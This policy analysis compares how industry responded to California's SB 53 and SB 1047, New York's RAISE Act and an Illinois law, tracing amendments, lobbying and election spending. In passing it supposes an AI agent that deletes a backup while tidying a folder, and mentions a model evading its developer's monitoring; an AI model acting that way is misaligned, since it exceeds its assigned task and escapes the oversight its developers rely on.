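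After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed the path it offered towards harmonisation with the federal government, and Meta called it a positive step. Neither company had said anything as favourable on the legislative record. Companies usually have little to gain by attacking a law the governor has just signed, so these statements are weak evidence of what they wanted in August.

Supporters and opponents both preferred federal rules. Anthropic wrote that federal rules would be ideal but that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus. TechNet's Robert Boykin said at the July hearing that incident reporting might be better coordinated nationally.

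### The trade associations

The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Business Software Alliance, the Consumer Technology Association and a Los Angeles business federation opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet, the CCIA and the Insights Association registered as "oppose unless amended", a formal position by which groups offer to drop their opposition if the bill is changed.

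Neither group changed much between July and September. The Bay Area Council spoke against the bill in July and is not on the September list, but the three main associations holding out for amendments still wanted them at the last hearing. The privacy committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared only late the previous week. This matters less for CalChamber, TechNet and the CCIA, whose lobbyists politely and very briefly restated their positions in person on 11 September. Ronak Daylami of CalChamber thanked Wiener for his work and referred the committee to the associations' joint letter.

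A Chamber of Progress representative told the July hearing, "We love CalCompute but remain opposed to the rest of the bill."

### What came out between July and September

The July bill was already far milder than SB 1047, and later amendments weakened it considerably further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added several requirements on 16 July, including the audits. In September, the committee listed the ways the bill had since been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main provisions in the committee's two analyses with what the companies had promised in Seoul.

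| Subject | July | September | Did the companies promise the July version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summarised to the state in confidence | No, only to share sensitive details with trusted actors |
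| Power to change which developers the bill covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the advice of the Department of Technology | No |
| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it leads to death or injury | No |
| Framework | Describes procedures "in specific detail" | Describes how the company "approaches" each subject | In part |
| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Company must publish its reasons | No separate duty | They promised not to release a model above their own thresholds |

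Most of what the amendments removed was never in the companies' promises, so Wiener's description of the bill became more accurate than when he first used it in July. But the amendments removed the parts of the bill that would have helped outsiders find out whether companies were keeping those promises. An auditor would have checked each company's compliance with its own protocol and sent the attorney general a summary. The committee also noted that contractors who work as outside red-teamers would no longer have whistleblower protection.

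The requirement in the last row of the table is different from the others. The July bill would have let a company release a catastrophically risky model, but the company would have had to explain publicly why it was doing so, how it had reached the decision, and what its tests might have missed. Few executives would want to publish that explanation. This requirement was the closest SB 53 came to the Seoul promise not to deploy, and it would have placed no burden on a company that kept the promise. If Wiener's aim was to codify what companies had said, dropping this requirement was odd.

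Some of the narrowing was in the definitions, where it was easier to miss. The July text counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The September text covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. For example, the July text would have covered the risk of a criminal gang using a model to plan and write an attack that does $2 billion of damage to a power grid, with gang members directing it throughout. The September text seems to leave that risk out. Developers could still address such attacks in their frameworks voluntarily, and several did, but SB 53 would not require them to describe how.

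The legislature also preempted local law by barring cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This was probably a small concession for the sponsors, since there was no obvious sign that cities planned to regulate frontier models.

A few changes made the bill stricter. In the committee's summary of the 8 July text, developers must write, implement and publish a protocol, and the September summary adds that they must "comply with" it. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The July amendments would have exempted frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but the later text required them to publish a few details about each new model. However, the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, so a developer with revenue of $300 million no longer had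 to write a full protocol and needed to publish little more than each new model's release date, languages and intended uses.

### Who weakened the bill

The committee's phrase about opposition concerns supports the view that lobbying weakened SB 53. The audit requirement is the clearest example. Daylami told the July hearing that CalChamber was "heavily concerned" about it, that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that a cottage industry of auditors would not make anyone safer. She pointed out that New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act without an audit requirement. Wiener acknowledged the disagreement. SB 53's audit requirement first appeared in print on 17 July. The CalMatters page on the bill shows that the legislature struck it from the text of 2 September, after the Appropriations Committee's vote.

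Daylami's argument against audits is weak. Developers understand their models best, but a bank also understands its own loans best, and regulators still want someone else to examine its accounts. The committee had tried to address the more practical objection, that there were too few competent auditors, by delaying the audit requirement until 2030.

CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, one of the sponsors, said the governor's office had also helped shape the final amendments. Adam Billen of Encode told the September hearing that the amendments came out of negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Wiener had said in July that, after the veto, he needed to be sure the administration was on board. Some cuts may therefore have been made to secure Newsom's signature. This explanation overlaps with industry pressure, since companies were lobbying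 Newsom as well, and the public record doesn't show who asked for which cut.

Money may also have been a factor. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to carry out its duties under the bill, and said it could not absorb the cost. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the September text assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. To cover $2 million a year from fines, the attorney general would have to win two cases annually at the new maximum.

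### The objections that remained

The associations' joint September letter contains five main complaints, most of which would apply equally if the companies had never made safety commitments. In the passages the committee reprinted, the associations neither denied that the leading developers had made such commitments nor argued that the commitments should stay voluntary.

They first objected to basing duties on company size and wanted the duties to depend on how dangerous a model was. They cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, as proof that a small company could build a powerful model. Newsom had made a similar point in his veto message, and his working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The complaint weakens Wiener's claim about a level playing field, since a capable rival with $400 million in revenue would escape the heavier duties. Wiener answered that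 few small companies build models above the computing threshold because training them is so expensive. That was reasonable in 2025, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions if it stops being true.

Opponents disagreed about how the bill treated small developers. CalChamber and its allies thought it asked too little of them, while the Chamber of Progress thought it would overwhelm startups with paperwork. The Chamber of Progress made its case in a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted, but its complaint was outdated by September, because startups no longer had to write a framework. The group also objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that does not appear in the committee's summary of the September text. Its letter was the only opposing argument reprinted for senators before their final vote. The sponsors' letter printed beside it was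 also outdated, since it still had developers reporting incidents to the attorney general.

Second, the associations wanted the bill to state that the original developer was not responsible for a model that an unaffiliated company had substantially changed. This is a fair drafting point, especially for developers who release their weights for anyone to download, but it has nothing to do with voluntary commitments.

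The associations' third concern was trade secrets, to which the codification argument is a partial reply. Twelve companies had published frameworks without obvious harm to their business, and SB 53 lets companies redact sensitive material, much as the Seoul text did. The associations objected to having to justify the redactions, and worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries of internal risks from the Office of Emergency Services. The sponsors couldn't point to an earlier promise in reply, because no company had promised to send California such summaries. The bill does require the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The associations' complaint that the summaries were due every three months was less fair, since a company can choose another reasonable schedule.

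They argued that California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, and that the AI industry did not need special whistleblower rules. Wiener could reply that an employee might see a serious danger that broke no law, though he could not say that companies had already promised such protections.

The complaint about penalties came closest to engaging with the codification argument, because it concerned what changes when a promise becomes law. A company that slips up on a voluntary commitment can apologise and fix the mistake, but under SB 53 it may owe a fine, even when the underlying task is familiar. The associations wrote that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive. They asked for a right to cure, which would give companies at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could punish it, and wanted enforcement limited to material failures.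 Daylami had argued in July that developers should not be liable for good-faith attempts to meet paperwork requirements while the science was changing quickly.

They overstated the danger somewhat. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, with a maximum of one million dollars. They also complained that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, but the bill lets it amend its report later. The September amendments had already given them an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

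Whether a right to cure is a good idea depends on the violation. If a company forgets to list one of its model's languages in a transparency report, nobody is worse off when it corrects the page three weeks later. But a company might promise outside testing for biological risks, skip it, and release the model on 1 June. With 60 days to cure, it could commission the tests in July and owe nothing, although the public would have had the untested model for weeks. If the tests found a serious problem, the company could not take back what people had already learned from the model. A company in a hurry would soon realize that it could skip the tests it had promised to run before release and run them within 60 days of being caught.

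The associations asked for a general cure period. One limited to clerical mistakes would have addressed their best example without creating this loophole, but the legislature adopted neither.

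## New York: the same argument against stronger opposition

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, when it still contained the release ban and the fines of $10 million and $30 million. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the bill, gives the votes by party in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025).

| | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 95–0 | 24–22 | 119–22 |
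| Senate | 37–1 | 21–0 | 58–1 |

Only one senator voted against the RAISE Act, while eight voted against SB 53, a much milder bill, that September. One reason may be the way New York makes laws. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that the governor can in effect ask for changes after the legislature has passed a bill. A legislator who liked the idea of an AI safety law but worried about the details could vote yes in June and leave Hochul to soften it in December. The vote totals are therefore fairly weak evidence that legislators wanted the release ban. Polling also found that 84% of New Yorkers favoured the bill, though Mowshowitz conceded that most of them cared very little about the subject.

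According to O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo*, Bores posted on X early on 13 June that developers had promised to keep people safe and that "this bipartisan bill ensures they keep that promise".

The sponsors had already made concessions. An early June version from the New York State Senate required an annual independent audit. Open States' *S 6953* shows that a new version replaced it on 9 June, three days before the vote. The audit requirement was apparently gone by then. Mowshowitz lists no audits in his account of the bill, and CalChamber's Ronak Daylami told California legislators in July that New York had passed its bill without them.

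The new version also narrowed a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. Under the earlier version, a developer was responsible if it had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The new version added that the harm had to be foreseeable and that the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

### Letters, memoranda and advertisements

New York bills don't normally get public hearings, according to Mowshowitz, so opponents made their case mostly in writing. On 10 June the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, academics and non-profits, warned the legislature's leaders that the bill would undermine New York's role as a hub for AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill and reportedly called legislators. City & State (2025) described the lobbying before the vote as intense and last-minute.

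After the vote, Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta, urged Hochul to veto the bill, the National Law Review reported. NetChoice did the same, as did the Chamber of Progress, which wrote that the bill lacked a clear rationale or any "demonstrated urgency".

The CCIA, which opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, criticised the RAISE Act through its Disruptive Competition Project but said that it did not reject all regulation of frontier models. It objected in particular to some New York lawmakers' attempt to add outside audits, arguing that auditors would have as much difficulty as developers in detecting a catastrophic harm in advance. If so, the developers' own tests may also miss such harms.

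*Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came closer to engaging with the codification argument. Its signatories asked legislators to target specific misuses of AI, enforce existing laws, and foster "industry best practices". They were defending the voluntary system, which the trade associations in California had not tried to do in the passages that legislators saw. Bores's answer, given to Transformer, was that he had written the bill because companies had not lived up to the spirit of their White House commitments. He said they were skipping safety checks and releasing models without publishing safety documents.

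The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, aimed its campaign at the public. Transformer found that the group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. It signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, one of which covered petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". It also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act and roughly the same amount on Facebook ads. The Google ads appeared more than six million times. Some of the Facebook ads linked to a form letter that readers could send to the governor, and ads on X warned that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs.

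The sponsors later said in a New York State Senate press release that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent "millions" trying to kill or weaken the bill. They gave no breakdown, and Transformer documented only one group's spending.

The campaign's most common complaint was that the bill would "crush small startups", in the words of American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill an eviction notice for the state's 9,000 AI startups. The complaint was false, or very nearly so, because the bill's main duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Transformer could name only one startup that the bill might cover, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, and a company that can spend $100 million on computing isn't small in the advertisements'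 sense.

The codification argument was little use against advertisements like these, and the spending threshold was a much better answer. The argument was about promises made by a handful of large developers, but the advertisements were about jobs at small companies that had made none.

The venture capitalists hadn't promised anything either. Bores told Transformer that he had shown the leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and a second one that December, and that some had responded in detail. He said others, including Californian venture capital groups, had declined to comment on the drafts and then become some of the loudest opponents. Bores was not a neutral witness, but his account is plausible, because a developer may find it more awkward to oppose a law that resembles its own promises than an investor who signed nothing would.

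### Jack Clark's criticism

Anthropic had no official position on the RAISE Act when it passed, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. But its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X the next day. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes his complaint that it was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions". Clark also thought 72 hours was too little time to report an incident, and that a company might get no chance to fix a deficient safety plan before the state penalised it. He worried that fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations would endanger smaller companies.

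Clark's criticism is harder to dismiss than the advertisements. Anthropic had one of the two best records on the White House commitments and had called for federal transparency rules earlier that month, so it is unlikely that he was simply trying to avoid keeping the company's promises.

His criticism of the definitions had merit. The bill's "safety incidents" included any unauthorised use of a frontier model, and any case of a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy a folder and it also deletes a backup. No user requested the deletion, and engineers could disagree about whether it is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If failing to report it could cost the developer up to $10 million, a cautious lawyer would advise reporting it, and the state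 might receive many reports of similarly minor incidents.

Clark was less convincing about the deadline, because a developer had to report only the date, why the event qualified, and a short plain statement of what had happened, which Mowshowitz thought could take two sentences. Bores replied that financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. He also rejected a right to correct violations before enforcement, which he said would leave the law toothless. Clark seems to have been wrong about smaller companies, for the same reason as the American Innovators Network.

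Clark wanted state bills to stick to transparency and avoid prescribing too much. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 three months later fits that view, since Wiener's bill was by then mostly about disclosure. Clark's objections are compatible with the codification argument, because a company can accept a legal duty to publish and follow its own safety framework and still object to a vague definition of an incident, or to a court deciding which risks are unreasonable.

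### The super PAC and the 2026 primary

In November 2025, while the bill was waiting for Hochul's decision, a super PAC called Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The group called the RAISE Act one of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that it expected to hold the United States back and help China win the AI race, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

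The Associated Press reported that by mid-June 2026 the committee had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The committee's funders included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, where Bores used to work. The committee said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

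Bores replied on CNBC that his opponents "don't want there to be any regulation whatsoever", according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025). While he waited for Hochul, he also kept telling reporters that the bill only put the companies' own commitments into law. This was awkward for Brockman, whose company had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, though his donations were not OpenAI's official position. But it did not answer the committee's stated objection, which was about whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. Companies had made their 2023 promises to the White House, so one could even cite them in favour of a federal law. The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better, but Congress had not passed one, and Gounardes told Transformer that it "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag".

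Some AI money supported Bores. In June 2026 he wrote an article whose headline, as listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), put Silicon Valley's spending against him at $10 million. Brown and colleagues found that groups partly funded by Anthropic had by then spent more than $10 million supporting him, and that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million. On those figures, more AI money supported Bores than Leading the Future had spent to defeat him.

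He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, a fellow State Assembly member. City & State (2026) reported a margin of roughly four percentage points with 98% of scanners reporting, and listed OpenAI and former mayor Michael Bloomberg among the night's winners.

The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, because Lasher had co-sponsored it. He is the first co-sponsor named in New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary*. He also had endorsements from Hochul, his former boss, and from Jerrold Nadler, the district's congressman. The margin was so small that the $7.6 million of hostile spending or either endorsement might have decided the race.

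Bores had warned that the spending would deter other politicians from regulating AI. It may well do so, whether or not it caused his defeat. Bores called his bill modest and still faced the campaign, so a legislator considering a similar bill now knows they could face one too.

### What Hochul changed

A veto seemed quite possible in June 2025, when traders on the prediction site Manifold gave the bill a 57% chance of becoming law. By October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, insiders told Transformer that they thought an outright veto was unlikely but feared Hochul would weaken the bill under industry pressure. The legislature sent it to her on 9 December. Two days later, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption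 Debate* describes. Hochul signed the bill anyway on 19 December.

In her signing memo, she faulted the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This was close to Clark's complaint. She signed the June text only because the legislature had agreed to replace most of it.

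Lawmakers introduced the chapter amendment on 6 January 2026. The Senate passed it on 28 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was passed by Senate*, and the Assembly followed on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. On a literal reading, the release ban was therefore in force from 19 March until the amendment postponed the whole act eight days later, though this probably made no practical difference.

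The table compares the June text with the chapter amendment, as the New York State Senate printed it, and with SB 53.

| Subject | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
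| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Court order to stop a violation | Available | Not provided | Not provided |
| Harm to people that counts | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services |
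| Fees on developers | None | A share of the new office's costs | None |

Nearly every change brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that developers don't yet face the substantial extra burden that advocates of federal preemption predicted.

Clark got much of what he asked for. The new definition of a critical safety incident leaves out the deleted backup, and the maximum fine fell by 90%. He did not get a longer deadline or a right to correct violations.

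Replacing the spending threshold with a revenue threshold also exempted companies without revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, from the main duties. Safe Superintelligence had not signed the Seoul commitments, so the legislature no longer required a framework from one of the few American companies that might train a frontier model but had never promised to publish a framework.

The new office is the largest addition. It can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider requiring developers to disclose more, including information gathered after an incident. Large developers must renew their disclosure statements at least every two years, and the office will publish a list of those that have filed them. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A year of fines would total $365,000, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, but the company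 would also be breaking the law by operating its models in New York. From 2028, the office must also report every year on incidents and recommend any changes to the act.

Members of the public can also send the office incident reports, so an outside researcher who finds a model evading its developer's monitoring could tell the state directly. But the office doesn't have to review these reports.

### Did the argument fail, or did the sponsors win more than it claimed?

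The codification argument arguably failed in New York until the bill more closely resembled the companies' voluntary commitments. Hochul removed the duties that companies found most threatening, including a release ban that relied on a court's judgement instead of the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the *New York Times* that having New York alongside California was "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a federal law.

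This explains some of the cuts, but not what Hochul kept. No developer had promised to report incidents within 72 hours, to file ownership details with a financial regulator, or to pay for the regulator's staff. If Hochul had wanted the act to match the promises, she could have rewritten the ban around the companies' own thresholds, as in the Seoul text, and dropped the fees. Instead, she dropped the ban and kept the fees.

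SB 53 explains the outcome better. The final act follows California's text even where that text is stricter, as with the lower threshold for deaths and injuries. When Hochul signed it, she said it built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. New York's legislature had passed its bill in June, almost four weeks before Wiener added any framework duties to SB 53, so it had no such model to copy. By December, SB 53 was law, signed by another Democratic governor and endorsed by Anthropic. It probably helped save the RAISE Act from a veto, and it also gave Hochul a ready-made replacement for the parts the industry disliked.

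The outcome can also be read as a success for the sponsors, because they won duties that nobody had promised. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act preserved several important provisions from the bill lawmakers approved. The sponsors also seem to have gained a little on fines, since Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million and the act allows $3 million for repeat violations.

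How much they won depends mainly on the new office. The 72-hour deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but it applies to far fewer events than the June text covered. The office would add little to SB 53 if it only collected forms, but it could add much more if it used its rulemaking power to set standards for frameworks. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects that the act expands executive power at the expense of the legislature. That objection would make little sense if the act only wrote down what companies had already agreed to do.

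The sponsors could hardly have won these duties with the codification argument, since it was no reason to create an office or charge a fee. Their bargaining position probably helped more. The legislature had already passed a much stricter bill, so Hochul had to either veto it and take the blame or get the sponsors to agree to a milder one. They could offer to give up the release ban and most of the fines. If Bores had written a bill in the spring that contained only what companies had promised, his slogan would have been more accurate, but he would have had much less to trade.

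## Whether the argument weakened industry opposition

Wiener made the codification argument for both of his bills in nearly the same words, but the results were very different. His office used it for SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and again a day later, when the bill cleared the Senate. OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. In July 2025 Wiener said much the same about SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed quiet in public, and Newsom signed it. Bores made the same argument for the RAISE Act, but its opponents still mounted an expensive campaign.

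So the argument wasn't enough to prevent industry opposition. It might still have helped a milder bill, but that is harder to establish. The table compares the three bills as the legislatures passed them.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties beyond existing promises | Shutdown switch, yearly audits, ban on unreasonably risky releases | Incident reports, confidential risk summaries, whistleblower protection | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, incident reports within 72 hours |
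| Liability | State could seek damages for harm, including punitive damages | Fines only | Fines and court orders, including over unreasonably risky releases |
| Largest fine | 30% of the cost of training computation | $1 million per violation | $30 million |
| Main developers | OpenAI opposed; Google and Meta critical; Anthropic mildly favourable | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI, Google and Meta silent in public | Anthropic neutral, though a co-founder criticised it; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the later, milder version |
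| Trade associations | Strongly opposed | Some opposed, others opposed unless amended | Several asked for a veto |
| Final votes | Assembly 49–15, Senate 29–9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Assembly 119–22, Senate 58–1 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed | Signed after the legislature agreed to replace most of it |

The vote figures for SB 1047 come from Wiener's office. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives the Assembly vote as 41–9, which is probably an early count.

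Both SB 1047 and SB 53 passed California's legislature comfortably. Senators voted almost the same way on the two bills. The Assembly vote shifted more, though new members elected in November 2024 may account for part of that. The important changes were in how openly companies fought the bills and in the response of the governor, who vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53.

Softening a bill doesn't always win votes. SB 1047 first passed the Senate 32–1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Wiener then softened it, partly at Anthropic's suggestion, and nine senators voted against the new version in August. By then the bill was the subject of a loud public campaign.

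### Whom the argument could persuade

A developer already knows its own safety commitments and practices, so it learns nothing when a senator points them out. The argument could affect a developer mainly by making public opposition embarrassing. A legislator or governor, however, might not know that companies already publish safety frameworks.

Existing practice could also have weakened opposition to SB 53 even if Wiener had never mentioned it, because companies that were already keeping their promises had less to change to comply with the bill.

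There is some evidence that embarrassment weakened the industry's opposition. Transformer reported that companies made most of their complaints about SB 53 in Wiener's office rather than in public op-eds. But embarrassment evidently did not stop OpenAI in August 2024, when it sent Wiener a letter marked "OPPOSE" despite having signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments (OpenAI, 2024). The argument had become somewhat stronger by 2025, because the Seoul deadline had passed and more companies, including Meta, had published frameworks.

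In 2024, the bill's opponents had also used the companies' voluntary commitments to support their case. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to leave the issue to the federal government, and said many of its members had signed the White House commitments for this reason. It cited draft federal guidance on AI risks as proof that the federal government was acting. This was a reasonable reply to Wiener, since the companies had made their commitments to the White House rather than to California, but it was weaker by 2025, after President Trump had revoked the executive order that required the guidance.

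### What people said about their reasons

Anthropic gave the clearest evidence that existing practice affected industry's position when it wrote that SB 53 would formalise what developers already did. But in the same letter, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Anthropic also credited the change in content from SB 1047. It said its support followed careful thought about the lessons of that bill, and it welcomed the move away from the earlier technical mandates.

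Anthropic already had a safety framework in 2024, but it did not endorse SB 1047 outright. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. Existing practice was apparently not enough to win a full endorsement from even the developer most receptive to the argument, which also needed a different bill.

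There is less evidence about legislators. Dixon heard the argument from Wiener in September 2025 and voted yes, but she had also voted yes in July. Legislators could have seen the same idea a year earlier, because the committee's staff wrote in 2024 that SB 1047's risk assessments resembled procedures developers already claimed to follow. In the remarks and letters discussed here, no legislator gives the companies' promises as the reason for changing a vote.

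The trade associations didn't use existing practice as a reason to drop their opposition, even though TechNet had cited it at the July hearing.

Analysts disagree about what shaped the industry's response. Brookings comes closest to crediting the argument. It observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, and describes the industry's first response as cautiously supportive. That is consistent with the argument having worked, but companies may also have supported the bill because it was easy to comply with. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, pointed instead to the change in penalties and to earlier worries about audits. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the response to reduced obligations, which it says satisfied some critics but not all. The evidence for the concessions is stronger, since the Assembly committee said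 outright that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns.

### Less liability and fewer duties

Industry complaints about the deleted provisions largely disappeared while some complaints about the rest continued, as one would expect if the concessions had quieted the industry. In 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce attacked SB 1047's shutdown switch, its rules for data centres that rent out computing power, and above all its liability for harm. It said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. By September 2025 the chamber and its allies were thanking Wiener for his amendments. Their remaining complaints included two from the year before: SB 53 used size to decide whom to cover, and it did not deal properly with models that other companies had modified.

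The chamber exaggerated the liability problem. It compared SB 1047 to a law making an engine designer automatically liable for any dangerous car, but in the same document it complained that the bill required "reasonable care". A developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defence.

Still, the exposure could have been large. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model will contribute to $2 billion of damage and that a court will make it pay the full amount. Its expected loss is $20 million. Under SB 53, the fine for a violation is at most $1 million however much damage follows. (The example overstates the difference between the bills, because a victim might be able to sue for negligence under ordinary law in either case.)

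Wiener stressed the absence of liability when he announced the expanded SB 53, ending one social media message with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). That was accurate about the bill's own penalties but slightly too reassuring because, as Transformer noted, a victim's lawyer could use the published frameworks to show a court what counts as reasonable care in the industry. A company that promised four weeks of biological testing and skipped it might then have to pay damages as well as a fine.

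The concessions only partly explain how industry opposition changed. The associations kept their formal positions after the last cuts, so the cuts seem to have made their opposition more polite and less public without winning their support.

### Newsom's experts and Anthropic's endorsement

Newsom's working group probably influenced him more than it influenced the companies, since he accepted a bill that resembled its report while the industry still had complaints. Wiener had limited SB 53 to whistleblowers and public computing until the report was finished. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had lobbied against SB 1047, which made it harder to dismiss the group as merely supporters of that bill.

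MultiState found the group's draft surprisingly close to the bill Newsom had vetoed. Transformer made a similar observation but noted that the final report didn't seriously discuss legal liability. Newsom could therefore sign a bill on the same subject without reversing himself on liability, the most disputed part of the old bill.

The report emphasised independent evaluation, but lawmakers removed the audit requirement from SB 53. The report gave Newsom a reason to sign the bill but did not settle the objections of the trade associations, which quoted it to argue against the bill.

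Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 had a more limited effect. It may have made it harder for opponents to speak for the whole industry, but it came only after the major concessions, and the three main industry associations still opposed the bill. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 despite Anthropic's qualified approval. A full endorsement may have reassured him this time, but it can't explain why OpenAI and Meta had already been quiet in public that summer.

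### Europe and Washington

Companies were accepting similar duties in Europe at the time, which may have lowered the cost of complying with California's, but this doesn't explain which companies were quiet about SB 53. If it did, the companies that had signed the European Code of Practice should have opposed SB 53 less than those that had not. Meta had refused to sign, but it was as quiet as OpenAI and Google. OpenAI had signed, and it used its signature to ask for an exemption.

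At the start of July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote could have pushed companies to negotiate, because they could no longer expect Congress to block SB 53 that summer, but it could equally have made them fight harder in the states. Wiener expanded his bill a week later. The vote may have encouraged him, but he had also just received the working group's final report, and it is unclear from the dates which mattered more. In New York, the campaign against the RAISE Act continued for months after the vote.

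The companies may have remained as opposed to state regulation as before but shifted their efforts to elections and federal lobbying. If so, they should have spent more on both while saying little about SB 53. Transformer reported that two super PACs opposed to AI regulation appeared in August 2025. One was Meta's own, focused on California. The other, Leading the Future, later spent millions against Bores. OpenAI had also reportedly hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections over the previous year.

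Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's talk of harmonising state, federal and European rules was an attempt to reduce the number of bills, but OpenAI may have sincerely wanted one national standard. It had also asked for federal regulation in its 2024 letter, while openly opposing SB 1047, so a preference for federal law can't by itself explain the change in 2025. The new political spending is a better explanation, and a good reason not to read the silence of OpenAI and Meta as acceptance.

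### Illinois as a fourth case

Developers sometimes support duties they never promised to accept, as they did in Illinois. The state's 2026 law resembles California's and New York's but requires annual outside audits, a duty California had removed. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

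TechNet still objected. Its representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The split between TechNet and the two developers is further evidence that a trade association's position does not reliably predict what each developer will accept.

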